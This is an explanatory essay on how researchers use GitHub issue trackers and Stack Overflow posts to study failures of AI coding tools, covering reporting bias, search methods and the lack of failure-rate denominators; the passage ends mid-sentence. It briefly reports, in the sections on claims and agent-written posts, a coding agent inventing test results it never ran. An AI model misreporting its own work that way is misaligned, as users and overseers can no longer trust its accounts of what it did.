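# Public Issue Trackers and Question-and-Answer Forums as Evidence of How Deployed AI Systems Fail

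## How a study turns public posts into findings about AI failures

Users of AI tools often report failures in public. A programmer whose coding assistant stops working can open a report on GitHub, where many software projects keep their source code, or ask for help on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The posts stay online, where anyone can read them, and the tool's developers sometimes reply. Software engineering researchers collect these posts, sort them by kind, and use the counts as evidence of how AI tools fail in ordinary use. A tool's maker usually has fuller records, but outsiders seldom see them.

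*Exploring the Problems, their Causes and Solutions of AI Pair Programming* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2023) identifies 1,355 problems in public posts about GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside a programmer's editor. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,864 bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, newer tools that can edit files and run commands themselves.

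### Issues, discussions and questions

An issue is a numbered post in a project's issue tracker, the public list where users and developers report problems with a piece of software and request changes. It has a title, a description and a thread of comments, in which the reporter, other users and developers compare symptoms and suggest workarounds. Many issues do not concern failures. GitHub's *About issues* recommends using them for bug reports, new features, ideas and anything else a team wants to write down. For example, one user opened an issue because Copilot would not install (#187), and another opened one to suggest a status indicator (#161).

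GitHub discussions are closer to a forum. GitHub's *About discussions* describes them as a place for questions, announcements and open-ended conversation, where maintainers (the people who run a project) can mark a comment as the answer. Copilot has its own category in GitHub's community forum, and the Copilot team asks users to leave feedback there.

On Stack Overflow, the basic unit is a question, which may receive votes and answers. In *co pilot suddenly missing and not working in vscode*, a user describes using Copilot for a week in VSCode, a code editor, before its icon and suggestions disappeared. Reinstalling the extension, signing out and in again, and reinstalling the editor did not help. An archived copy of the page shows a score of 3 and no answers.

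Tags and labels help readers, and later researchers, find such posts. A tag is a topic word on a forum question. Stack Overflow allows at most five per question and lets other users correct them (*What are tags, and how should I use them?*). A tracker label is a category, such as "bug", that a reporter, a maintainer or a bot attaches to an issue. Every new GitHub project starts with the nine labels listed in GitHub's *Managing labels*. They include "bug" for an unexpected problem or unintended behaviour, "enhancement" for a feature request, "question" for a post that needs more information, and "wontfix" for work that will not continue. Discussions can carry labels too. In GitHub's *Copilot Discussions*, the thread "Why is my GitHub Copilot access removed?" has the labels "Question" and "inactive", and software added "inactive" automatically.

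An issue is either open or closed, but a closed issue may not have been fixed. According to GitHub's *Closing an issue*, people close issues when they have fixed a bug, when they have acted on feedback, or to show that they plan no work. Both maintainers and the person who opened an issue can close it. GitHub's manual page *gh-issue-close* lists three possible reasons for closing an issue, "completed", "not planned" and "duplicate". The recorded reason can also mislead, because until September 2022 GitHub's bot for stale issues, those in which nobody has written for a long time, closed them by default as "completed", the same reason given for a fixed bug. The default is now "not planned".

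### One post, followed to a percentage

Zhou and colleagues collected GitHub discussions about Copilot on June 18, 2023. They wanted to know both what problems users had and how they solved them, so they took only discussions with an answer, which gave them 925 in the Copilot category. Two of the researchers read these and kept the 706 that had specific information about using Copilot. One of the 706 was discussion #10598, from a user whose Copilot had suddenly stopped giving inline suggestions, the pieces of code that appear at the cursor as a programmer types.

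The first author then summarized the post in a short code, "Stopped Giving Inline Suggestions", and compared it with the codes for other posts. The author grouped similar codes under "functionality failure", a type for breakdowns in the features that generate code. That type and five others, such as failed logins and failed installations, belong to the broad category "operation issue". The second and third authors checked the result. Any category that a researcher or a language model assigns to a post for a study is an annotation, which can differ from the post's existing tracker label.

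The study counted a problem once even if several users described it, and counted each problem separately when a post described more than one. The 1,321 remaining posts from GitHub and Stack Overflow yielded 1,355 problems. Of these, 226 (16.7%) were functionality failures, including the one user's missing suggestions. Functionality failures were part of a broader category, operation issues, which made up 57.5% of all the problems.

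These percentages are shares of the distinct problems in closed or answered posts, so 16.7% does not mean that Copilot fails one time in six. The Stack Overflow user whose icon vanished had much the same problem as the person who posted #10598, but a researcher who includes only answered posts will not count that user's post.

### The chain from failure to count

For #10598 to be included in the total, a failure had to happen, the user had to notice it and post about it, a search had to find the post, the filters had to keep it, an annotator had to assign it to a category, and someone had to count the posts in that category. Failures are lost at every step. The total can also include posts that don't belong, such as false matches, which a search returns even though they contain nothing usable about the tool.

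For any one kind of failure, the arithmetic is roughly this:

count = failures × share noticed × share posted × share found × share kept × share correctly annotated + wrong entries

Each share is a fraction of what was left after the previous step. If every kind of failure is lost at the same rate, the total count is too low but the proportions between kinds stay correct. If the rates differ, the proportions are wrong too. As an invented example, suppose a tool crashes 10,000 times and makes 10,000 silent errors, meaning wrong results with no crash, warning or error message. Users notice every crash but only a fifth of the silent errors. If they write about one post for every 100 failures they notice, there will be 100 posts about crashes and 20 about silent errors. A researcher who finds all 120 posts and annotates them correctly will report that silent errors are 17% of failures, when they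 are actually half.

### Precision, recall and specificity

Three measures describe how well a search, a filter or an annotator separates relevant posts from irrelevant ones. Suppose 100 posts mention a tool, 40 of them actually report a failure, and a filter selects 35 of the 100.

| | Reports a failure | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Left out | 10 | 55 | 65 |
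| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Precision is the share of selected posts that are relevant (30 of 35, or 86%). Recall is the share of relevant posts that the filter selected (30 of 40, or 75%). Specificity is the share of irrelevant posts that the filter left out (55 of 60, or 92%).

The final count of 35 is close to the true count of 40 only because the five wrong entries partly offset the ten missing ones. Precision also depends on the share of posts that report a failure. If the same filter is applied to 100 other posts, of which only 4 report a failure, it selects 3 of those 4 at the same recall and wrongly selects 8 of the other 96 at the same specificity. Its precision is then 3 of 11, or 27%.

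Precision is easier to check than recall or specificity, because a researcher only has to reread the posts the filter selected. To check recall and specificity, someone has to read posts the filter excluded. If the filter is a search across all of GitHub, there are too many excluded posts to read them all.

### The model and the harness

When an AI tool fails, the language model inside it may not be at fault. A coding agent, for example, is a tool that carries out programming tasks in many steps. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) describe it as a language model inside a harness, the ordinary software around the model. As *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it, the harness controls what the model sees, how its actions are executed and when the episode ends.

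The harness and the model work in a loop. The harness sends the model instructions and the history so far. The model replies with a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or edit a file. If it requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and sends everything back. Zhang and colleagues count six parts in a typical coding tool, any of which can contain a bug: the user interface, prompt preparation, the connection to the model, tool request handling, command execution, and the memory of what has happened so far.

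*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from issue trackers. In Codex issue 4337, the model called an ordinary command, which timed out. The harness killed the main process but missed a child process, then waited for output that would never end. To the user, Codex just looked busy. In issue 668 of CrewAI, a kit for building agents, the model called a tool without specifying which "coworker" the question was for. The harness passed along an empty value, the tool's code broke on it, and the user got a raw Python error. This failure is harder to attribute to the model or the harness alone, because a better version of either would have prevented it.

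Users see only the combined result of the model and the product around it, and their diagnosis can be wrong. In March and April 2026, many complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products. The company had lowered the default for how long the model reasons before it answers. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour. And a new instruction to keep replies short lowered the score on one of the company's evaluations by 3%. The API, which outside developers use to reach the models directly, was unaffected. Users had correctly reported that something was broken before Anthropic's own tests could reproduce it, but a researcher who labeled their posts "model got worse" would have recorded the wrong cause.

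Benchmark scores also mix the effects of the model and the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on *SWE-bench Pro*, a set of programming tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Part of a gap like this may be due to chance. Liu and Han point out that most published harness comparisons run each setup only once, while scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup on a related benchmark differed by up to 6 points.

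### Five claims, from least to most demanding

One well-documented post is enough to establish that a type of failure occurs. In Codex issue 6562, the agent reported that it had started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of any such call. This case shows that an agent can invent its own test results, however rarely it does so.

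To identify the kinds of failure, researchers need a varied sample of posts, which they sort until new posts stop adding new kinds. Zhang and colleagues built their first set of categories from 600 issues, 200 for each tool, and extended it when a later issue did not fit. Such a list can be sound even if the sample badly misrepresents how common each kind of failure is. But it will omit failures that nobody noticed, however many posts the researchers read.

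When a study finds that one kind of failure makes up a given share of reports, that share depends on which reports the study collected. Among 255 reports of bugs that arise between model and harness, Chen and colleagues found 108 silent errors, or 42%. The reports came from four projects, and the share was 68% for Codex (56 of 82), 39% for CrewAI (14 of 36), 37% for Gemini CLI (33 of 90) and 11% for LangChain (5 of 47), a kit for building agents. If more of the reports had come from LangChain, the overall share would have been lower, even with no change in how any of the four projects behaves.

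An issue tracker can't show how often a tool fails, because people don't open issues when it works, so the total number of attempts is unknown. The number of users can't be used instead. Copilot had 1.3 million paying users by February 2024, but dividing 226 functionality failures by 1.3 million would not give a failure rate, since a problem that affected thousands of users could count once and nobody knows how often each of them used the tool. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could calculate rates in *When Agents Fail* because they launched the attempts themselves. They recorded 52,168 attempts and divided the number that ended normally with a gradable result by the number they had scheduled.

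To claim that one tool is less reliable than another, a study needs a failure rate for each, measured on the same work. Raw counts of reports are not enough. Zhang and colleagues ended up with 2,343 bugs for Claude Code, 1,192 for Codex and 329 for Gemini CLI, but Gemini CLI's tracker held 7,988 issues, about twice as many as Codex's. Only 8% of Gemini CLI's issues were closed and labeled "bug", against 49% of Codex's. I see no reason to think that Gemini CLI's users had so many fewer problems to report; differences in how the two teams label and close issues could produce the gap on their own.

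Two tools can be hard to tell apart even in a proper experiment. Liu and Han ran seven models through three harnesses on the same tasks, then repeated the same combinations unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same harness also changed 13%. They calculate that with so few tasks, a real difference of a dozen points between two harnesses would be detected only about half the time, and that detecting a 5-point difference 80% of the time would take about 445 tasks.

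## Which failures reach a public forum

Users notice and report some kinds of failure far more often than others, so the posts on a forum are a skewed sample even before a researcher searches them.

Three quantities determine the skew. For each kind of failure, let f be the number of times it happens, n the chance that the user notices it, and r the chance that a user who has noticed it posts about it. The expected number of reports is f × n × r, and the share of reports that belong to kind i is

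share of i among reports = fᵢ·nᵢ·rᵢ ÷ Σⱼ fⱼ·nⱼ·rⱼ

where the sum runs over every kind of failure, including i.

Suppose a hypothetical tool makes 1,000 silent errors and crashes 100 times. Users notice 20% of the silent errors and post roughly 5% of those. They notice every crash and post roughly 30%, because a crash stops their work and leaves an error message to paste into a report.

| | Failures (f) | Noticed (n) | Posted if noticed (r) | Reports | Share of failures | Share of reports |
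|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 10 | 91% | 25% |
| Crashes | 100 | 100% | 30% | 30 | 9% | 75% |

A crash has a 30% chance of being posted and a silent error has a 1% chance, a ratio of 30 to 1. A researcher who knew that ratio could correct the distortion without knowing n or r separately. Dividing the 30 crash reports by 30 gives 1, compared with 10 reports of silent errors, so crashes are 1 in 11 failures, which is the correct 9%. The result depends heavily on the ratio, though. A researcher who guessed 10 to 1 would estimate that crashes are 23% of failures, and one who guessed 100 to 1 would estimate 3%.

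Changes over time can mislead in the same way. Suppose the developers add a check that warns users about suspicious results, and users now notice 60% of the silent errors. Reports of silent errors rise from 10 to 30 and total reports from 40 to 60, even though the tool fails as often as before. If the developers instead fix half the crashes and leave silent errors alone, silent errors rise from 25% to 40% of reports without becoming more common.

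The formula also simplifies by treating each failure as a separate chance of a post. Someone whose tool crashes twenty times will usually write about it once, and the next person may find that issue and comment on it instead of opening another. So r tends to fall as a failure becomes more common, and a count of issues understates the most widespread failures most.

### Failures that users miss or keep private

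Users can be wrong even about whether a tool is helping them. Becker and colleagues ran an experiment in which software developers worked with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The developers believed that it had cut the time they needed by 20%, but it had added 19%. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, caution that this agent had limited capabilities and that the developers used it interactively, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. Still, people who think a tool saved them time don't open an issue about the time they lost, so public trackers will contain almost no reports of this kind of failure.

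Users who do notice a failure have more and more alternatives to a public forum. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83% of respondents look for answers with a search engine and 70% ask an AI. When a programmer asks a chatbot why an extension will not load, the exchange stays private. For *When Agents Fail: A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in LLM Agents*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) collected posts from people who build agents. They write that developers' preference for AI help reduces the quantity and quality of the data on the usual sites, and they added the forums of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find more.

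Other reports go to people who keep them confidential. A company that pays for a tool may write to the vendor's support desk, and many software projects ask users to report security flaws privately, so that attackers do not read about them first. Some of the most serious failures may therefore be missing from a public tracker even though users reported them.

One remedy is to ask people directly. In the best-known early example, which predates the current tools, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues studied mistakes in programs built on neural networks (*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, 2019). They read 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow, then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners about problems they had met in their own work. The interviews revealed a variety of faults that had not appeared in either public source. The finished taxonomy has five top-level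 categories and 92 types of fault, according to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024).

Twenty interviews therefore exposed gaps in a sample of more than a thousand public items. Reading another thousand items might have filled some of those gaps, but not the ones where r is near zero. Humbatova and colleagues then surveyed 21 other developers, and at least half of them had experienced each of 13 fault categories, out of 15 in the survey. Unlike a count of posts, this result has a known denominator, the 21 respondents. But it measures the share of developers who have ever met a kind of fault, not how often the fault occurs. Interviews depend on n as much as posts do, because people can't describe a failure they never noticed.

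### Tools with no public tracker

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI have public trackers on GitHub, where many of their users already have accounts. Many other AI products have no public tracker. Consumer chat apps take complaints mostly through help pages and feedback buttons, and only the company sees them. Some users complain on social media, but their posts rarely include the details needed in a bug report, such as the version number, error message or steps to reproduce the problem.

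A tool that a company builds for its own staff may leave no public record of its failures. Meta's CodeCompose, a code-completion tool, generated 8% of the code written across the company, according to a study that Robbes and colleagues cite. An outsider searching GitHub would find few or no reports of its failures, and could not conclude anything about its quality from that.

People also deal with AI systems they did not choose. A patient whose doctor uses an AI note-taker, or a customer who reaches a company's chatbot, may not know which product is involved and has little reason to look for its issue tracker. Research based on trackers therefore concentrates on tools for programmers. These users are unusually good at spotting and describing software faults, so both n and r are probably lower for almost any other group.

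### Why report counts have no denominator

Even a complete list of reports would not give a failure rate, because a tracker does not record how much people used the tool. Thirty reports of crashes could come from 100 crashes in 1,000 sessions, a rate of 10%, or from 100 crashes in a million sessions, which is 0.01%.

A denominator for the bug counts in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* could come from another source, though the resulting rates may mislead. Coding agents leave visible traces on GitHub, such as a line naming the agent as co-author of a change, and Robbes and colleagues counted these in October 2025. Dividing the bug counts by the number of traces gives the following.

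| Tool | Bugs in the study | Traces on GitHub | Bugs per 10,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2,343 | 3.0 million | 8 |
| Codex | 1,192 | 4.4 million | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | 329 | 54,600 | 60 |

Gemini CLI had the fewest bugs but has by far the highest "rate" in the last column, about 22 times that of Codex. That column is meaningless because the three tools leave traces in different ways. Most of Claude Code's traces are co-author lines on individual changes. Codex marks both the branch and the label of a pull request (a proposed set of changes), so a single piece of work can count twice. Gemini's total includes traces of Gemini Code Assist, a separate product. Users can also switch the markings off or keep the agent's files out of the shared project. More than 40% of the projects with some sign of an agent had none in the record of changes.

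Telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker, is a better source. It can record every suggestion a tool shows and whether the user accepted it. CodeCompose's users accepted 22% of its suggestions. That figure has a proper denominator, but it isn't a measure of correctness, since programmers may reject good code and some of the accepted suggestions were surely wrong, so someone still has to judge the output. Telemetry also usually belongs to the vendor, but Izadi and colleagues wrote their own editor extension, collected data from 1,200 users, and used it to examine the model's failures.

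Surveys can estimate how many people use a tool and how heavily. In the Stack Overflow survey, Claude Code (66%) and GitHub Copilot (59%) were the most popular agents, and 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. Researchers can use these figures to check whether one tool has more reports simply because it has more users. The figures don't include the number of attempts, and people who have given up on Stack Overflow are probably less likely to answer its survey. A survey could also estimate r by asking people who recently encountered a failure whether they posted about it, which would help studies of AI tools a great deal.

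Logged sessions come closest to providing the data needed to calculate a failure rate. If researchers have complete records of what a tool did, they can check a random sample of sessions, including those in which the user was satisfied. They can then count the attempts and failures, and compare the failures with the user's reactions to see how many the user noticed. Such records are hard to access, however. Codex keeps detailed records of its prompts and actions and links to them from its pull requests, but outsiders could not open the links when Robbes and colleagues wrote. Bouzenia and Pradel analysed 120 logs of agents at work, but those agents were solving benchmark problems, with no user present to notice failures.

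### A comparison with drug side effects

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. They collect voluntary reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, who also have to notice the problem, connect it to the product and take the time to write. Researchers have measured how many side effects these reports miss by comparing them with the results of more thorough searches. Hazell and Shakir's review of 37 such studies, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported.

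The loss is smaller for serious reactions. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median loss was 85%, so about 15 in 100 were reported. Comparing the two medians suggests that serious reactions are roughly two and a half times as likely to be reported as side effects in general, though the medians come from different sets of studies.

The 94% figure should not be applied to AI tools, for which nobody seems to have made comparable measurements. Posting on GitHub may be easier than filling in a medical form, and an AI tool can fail many times in an afternoon. But the way regulators use such reports does apply. They treat an unexpected cluster as a reason to investigate, and use other data, such as prescription records, to estimate how common the side effect is.

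### The decline of Stack Overflow

The chance that a user posts on a given forum can also fall sharply within a few years. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the number of new questions on Stack Overflow, using a public query in the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, which lets anyone search the site's database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
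| November 2022 (ChatGPT launches) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The query leaves out deleted questions. As PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) points out, moderators and users have had more time to delete old questions than new ones, so the true decline is probably a little steeper than these figures show. The query could have included deleted questions, since the Data Explorer also has a table that includes deleted posts, which jpluimers (2026) uses for similar graphs in *Stack Overflow’s forum is dead thanks to AI*.

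The counts for recent months are also unstable. For July 2026, PPC Land reported 1,442 questions in August, and Cornelißen reported 1,175 in October. Deletions could explain that drop, but for June the later figure is higher, 1,705 against 1,076, which deletions can't explain. A study that relies on the exact number for a single month should save its own copy of the data. By either count, the monthly total has fallen more than 99% from its peak.

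AI tools caused only part of that fall. The monthly count had already dropped by 47% when ChatGPT came out, and many users blame strict moderation and a harsh tone towards beginners. But ChatGPT clearly sped up the decline. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* summarises a study in *PNAS Nexus* that compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms whose users had restricted access to ChatGPT. Within six months of the launch, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to those platforms.

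Stack Overflow has not disputed the counts. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'* (2026) quotes at length a reply of October 29, 2026, in which the company's head of community argues that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the loss of that knowledge. The reply adds that the public forum is only one part of the business and that AI companies use its content to train and improve their models. The chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had already made a similar case in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), adding that engineering teams at over 25,000 organisations use the company's private product, Stack Internal. This may well be a good defence of the business, but someone studying AI failures can't read what those teams write to each other.

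The remaining posts also differ from the missing ones. In the survey, 64% of respondents said they visit less for simple questions, and the company says in its reply that developers report asking more advanced ones. Chatbots can often solve problems such as a missing setting or a wrong version number, so reports of these failures have probably declined fastest. A study could therefore find that the share of difficult failures on Stack Overflow rose between 2023 and 2026 even if the tools had not changed.

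The decline also creates a problem for studies that pool several years. According to PPC Land's annual totals, people asked about 1.31 million questions from January 2023 to July 2026, about 60% of them in 2023 and less than 1% in 2026. Questions about AI tools may not follow the same pattern, but researchers who pool the years should check when those questions were asked. Otherwise, the results may mostly describe products that have since changed greatly.

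Some of the discussion has moved from Stack Overflow to GitHub Issues. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer, told ITPro that he used to visit Stack Overflow ten times a day but now usually ends up on GitHub Issues, where he can read what a library's own developers say about a problem. This shift helps studies of issue trackers but makes comparisons over time harder, because a failure that would have become a Stack Overflow question in 2021 may now be a comment under a GitHub issue.

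### The people who answer

Departures among people who answer questions can also affect which failures are studied, because some studies, including Zhou and colleagues' study of Copilot, keep only answered posts. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), he found that users with high reputation scores, earned through others' votes on their posts, left at an accelerating rate after generative AI became widely available in 2022. Less established contributors still tended to leave first, but their departures did not speed up in the same way, so the gap between the groups narrowed.

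TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* described this as the best contributors "leaving in droves", which is a stronger claim than a narrowing gap. Ching's explanation is that experts lose the motivation to contribute once a chatbot's answer looks as good as theirs. That is plausible, but departure dates alone don't show whether experts left for that reason or a simpler one, such as having fewer questions to answer.

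In an earlier study, Burtch presents data from October 2021 to March 2023 in which the decline in participation on Stack Overflow was concentrated among newer users, while developer communities on Reddit showed no decline. This seems to conflict with the later finding, but both could hold if newcomers left first and experts then began to catch up. Failure researchers have fewer reports of beginners' problems as newcomers leave, and fewer answers that establish what went wrong as experts leave.

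### Posts written by AI agents

AI agents now write some of the posts themselves. An agent can open an issue, comment on one or draft text that its user submits. Robbes and colleagues can detect an agent in an issue when its own GitHub account replies or when someone mentions that account. If the agent works through its user's account, the post looks like any other. Researchers could look for stylistic clues, such as unusually thorough descriptions or frequent emojis, but these change with each new model, and many people write that way too. The share of issues that agents write is therefore unknown.

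Agents that write reports can change both n and r. An agent reading its own error log may spot a failure that its user would have missed, which raises n. It can also draft a report in seconds, which raises r for people who use agents this way and leaves it unchanged for everyone else. The number of reports on a tracker could therefore surge simply because its users started having agents write them. These reports may also be less reliable, because an agent that invents test results, as one did in Codex issue 6562, can also invent the details of a bug report. Some issues that involve agents don't describe a failure of the tool, because developers also use issues to assign tasks to agents.

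Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content soon after ChatGPT appeared, but it has since opened Stack Overflow for Agents, a separate site that was in beta in the autumn of 2026. Agents can use it to share what they have learned and check each other's solutions. According to PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, they use "Today I Learned" posts and blueprints more than questions and answers. An agent that has worked around a fault in a tool may therefore record it as a tip, which a researcher who collects only questions will miss.

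## Searching by keyword, by tag and by forum category

When a tool has its own issue tracker, researchers can download the whole tracker. But reports about GitHub Copilot were spread across GitHub and Stack Overflow, so Zhou and colleagues had to search for them. They searched issues and Stack Overflow posts by keyword, collected all the discussions in one forum category, and decided against using the Stack Overflow tag. Their results describe Copilot as it was in June 2023 and are now out of date, but researchers still face the same choice of search methods.

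### The search for Copilot in June 2023

The researchers used the keyword "Copilot" to search all of GitHub for closed issues and Stack Overflow for answered posts. They included only posts written after June 29, 2021, when Copilot's technical preview began. They then added the answered discussions described earlier and kept only posts from the three sources that had specific information about using Copilot.

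| Source | Selected by | Collected | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues | Keyword | 4,057 | 473 | 11.7% |
| Stack Overflow posts | Keyword | 679 | 142 | 20.9% |
| GitHub discussions | Category | 925 | 706 | 76.3% |
| Total | | 5,661 | 1,321 | 23.3% |

When searching by keyword, the researchers had to read almost eight posts for each one they kept, compared with 1.3 when searching by category. Many of the keyword results used the word in another sense or mentioned the product only in passing. Discussions made up a sixth of the posts they collected but more than half of those they kept. The published percentages pool the three sources, so they depend on how many posts came from each, just as the overall share of silent errors in Chen and colleagues' study depended on which projects supplied the reports.

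Operation issues made up more than half of all problems. Among them, failed logins (198) and failures to start (193) were nearly as common as functionality failures. Compatibility issues, mostly clashes with code editors or other plug-ins, made up 15.6% of all problems, and feature requests made up 14.9%. Complaints about the user experience accounted for 4.3%, and concerns about copyright, privacy and policy for 3.3%.

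Only 59 problems (4.4%) concerned the content of the suggested code, and two of those involved insecure code. Yet Fu and colleagues, whom Zhou and colleagues cite, found security weaknesses in 29.8% of 452 pieces of Copilot code on GitHub. Zhou and colleagues suspect that users are less likely to report bad suggestions than trouble running the tool, and that some lack the experience to recognise insecure code.

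The study also looked for causes and solutions, but recorded them only if the person with the problem or the Copilot team had confirmed them. It recorded causes for 28.9% of the problems, most often an internal error at Copilot or a failed network connection. It recorded solutions for 36.7%, most often a fix by the Copilot team or a change of settings. Almost two thirds of the problems had no confirmed solution, even though every post was closed or answered.

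### Keyword or tag

Zhou and colleagues say they did not use the "Copilot" tag on Stack Overflow because a keyword search produces a "more exhaustive" dataset. They report no tag search for comparison, so this is an assumption. It holds only if many relevant posts lack the tag and few lack the keyword.

There is good evidence that relevant posts often lack the right tag. *Limiting Tags Fosters Efficiency* (Santos, Burghardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that Stack Overflow users pick tags from an existing vocabulary and that only experienced users can propose new ones. The earliest questions about a new product therefore can't have its tag unless somebody adds it later. Users may also choose tags that are too general. *How Do Users Revise Architectural Related Questions on Stack Overflow* (de Dieu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about software architecture whose tags named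 only a programming language, a web framework and "web". It adds that some users attach as many tags as they can to attract readers, so a tag search can also return irrelevant posts.

It is less clear that relevant posts nearly always contain the word "Copilot". The Stack Overflow user whose icon disappeared titled the question "co pilot suddenly missing and not working in vscode". A search for "Copilot" finds that question only if the name also appears elsewhere as one word. Other users may name Copilot only in the tag, then ask why their inline suggestions have stopped or paste an error message that doesn't include the name.

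A search that returns more posts does not necessarily find more of the relevant ones. The keyword search returned 679 Stack Overflow posts, but only 142 were relevant. If a tag search had returned 200 posts, 150 of them relevant, it would have been more exhaustive.

The main argument for tags is that they reflect a person's judgment of what a question is about, which other users can correct. Santos and colleagues studied how well tags help people find questions, using 17.7 million questions posted up to May 2019. They measured how uncertain someone who knows only one of a question's tags would still be about which question it is:

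uncertainty = Σ p(t) × log₂ n(t)

Here p(t) is tag t's share of all tag uses, and n(t) is the number of questions with that tag. A tag on 1,024 questions leaves 10 bits of uncertainty, and a tag on 64 questions leaves 6. The average uncertainty rose as the site grew but began to level off after 2016, so tags kept much of their power to narrow a search.

This measure does not account for recall, however, so a tag can score better because it misses posts. If 128 questions concern a product and all of them have its tag, the tag leaves 7 bits of uncertainty. If only 64 of them have the tag, it leaves 6 bits and looks more efficient, but a researcher who relies on it will miss half of the questions.

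A forum category avoids some of these problems, because a post in the Copilot category doesn't need to name the product. Zhou and colleagues also valued the category because the Copilot team reads it and often replies, which helps establish the causes of problems. But it leaves out discussions of Copilot in other projects' forums, and the researchers acknowledge that including them could have changed their counts.

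### Three searches by one research group

Members of the same group had already searched Stack Overflow for the word "copilot" in *Practices and Challenges of Using GitHub Copilot* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2023). They later extended that work in *Demystifying Practices, Challenges and Expected Features of Using GitHub Copilot* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2023), and ran the search for it on the same day as Zhou and colleagues ran theirs.

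| Study | Search date | Stack Overflow posts found | Kept | Discussions found | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, first study | November 23, 2022 | 521 | 169 (32%) | 655 | 655 (100%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, extended study | June 18, 2023 | 678 | 303 (45%) | 927 | 927 (100%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | June 18, 2023 | 679 | 142 (21%) | 925 | 706 (76%) |

The two searches of June 18 returned almost the same number of posts, but Zhang and colleagues kept more than twice as many from Stack Overflow as Zhou and colleagues did. Zhang's group required only that a post provide information referring to Copilot, while Zhou's group required specific information about its use. Zhang's group also treated every discussion in the category as relevant, though about a quarter of them contained nothing usable under the stricter rule.

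Zhou and colleagues describe their 925 discussions as answered, while Zhang and colleagues describe their 927 as all the discussions in the category. If both descriptions are right, only two discussions in the category had no answer, which is hard to believe of a support forum. At least one paper's description of its selection is probably incomplete.

Between November and June, the number of Stack Overflow results grew by 157 and the number of relevant posts by 134. The researchers had kept about a third of the earlier results, but they seem to have kept about 85% of the new ones. People may have increasingly used the search term to mean GitHub's product, which would make it a better search term, or the researchers may have become more lenient. To find out, the same people could judge a mix of old and new posts without seeing the dates.

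The findings differ too. Zhang and colleagues found in June 2023 that poor-quality code made up 8.9% of the limitations they counted, but Zhou and colleagues put all complaints about suggested code at 4.4% of problems. The studies also used different categories, and only Zhang and colleagues counted a complaint again when another user repeated it, so the inclusion rules can't explain the whole gap.

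### Combining tags and text

Researchers can reduce the weaknesses of a single tag by starting from it and adding related ones. For each candidate tag they calculate two shares:

relevance = questions with both the candidate and the starting tag ÷ questions with the candidate

significance = questions with both ÷ questions with the starting tag

A candidate tag has to pass a threshold for both relevance and significance. For a dataset of security questions in *PUMiner*, Le, Hin and colleagues (2020) started from every tag containing the word "security" and required candidates to have a relevance above 10% and a significance above 1%. This added five tags: cryptography, csrf, passwords, sql-injection and xss.

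Suppose an invented AI tool has a tag that appears on 400 questions, and a researcher applies the same thresholds to three candidates.

| Candidate tag | Questions | Also with the tool's tag | Relevance | Significance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's chat feature | 50 | 30 | 60% | 7.5% | Added |
| A popular code editor | 60,000 | 160 | 0.3% | 40% | Rejected |
| An old name for the tool | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.75% | Rejected |

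The relevance threshold excludes the code editor tag, which would bring in tens of thousands of unrelated questions, and the significance threshold excludes the old name tag, which is a good match but too rare. Every tag for a new product is rare at first, so a researcher might lower the significance threshold or check the rare candidates by hand.

The method can only find tags that people use together with the starting tag. If most authors leave out the tool's own tag because they think the chat feature's tag is enough, the chat feature's tag will have low relevance even though every question with it belongs in the study.

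A content filter, which looks for keywords in the text, can find posts that have none of the chosen tags. Le, Croft and colleagues (2020), in *A Large-scale Study of Security Vulnerability Support on Developer Q&A Websites*, combined the two for questions about security flaws. They worked in four steps:

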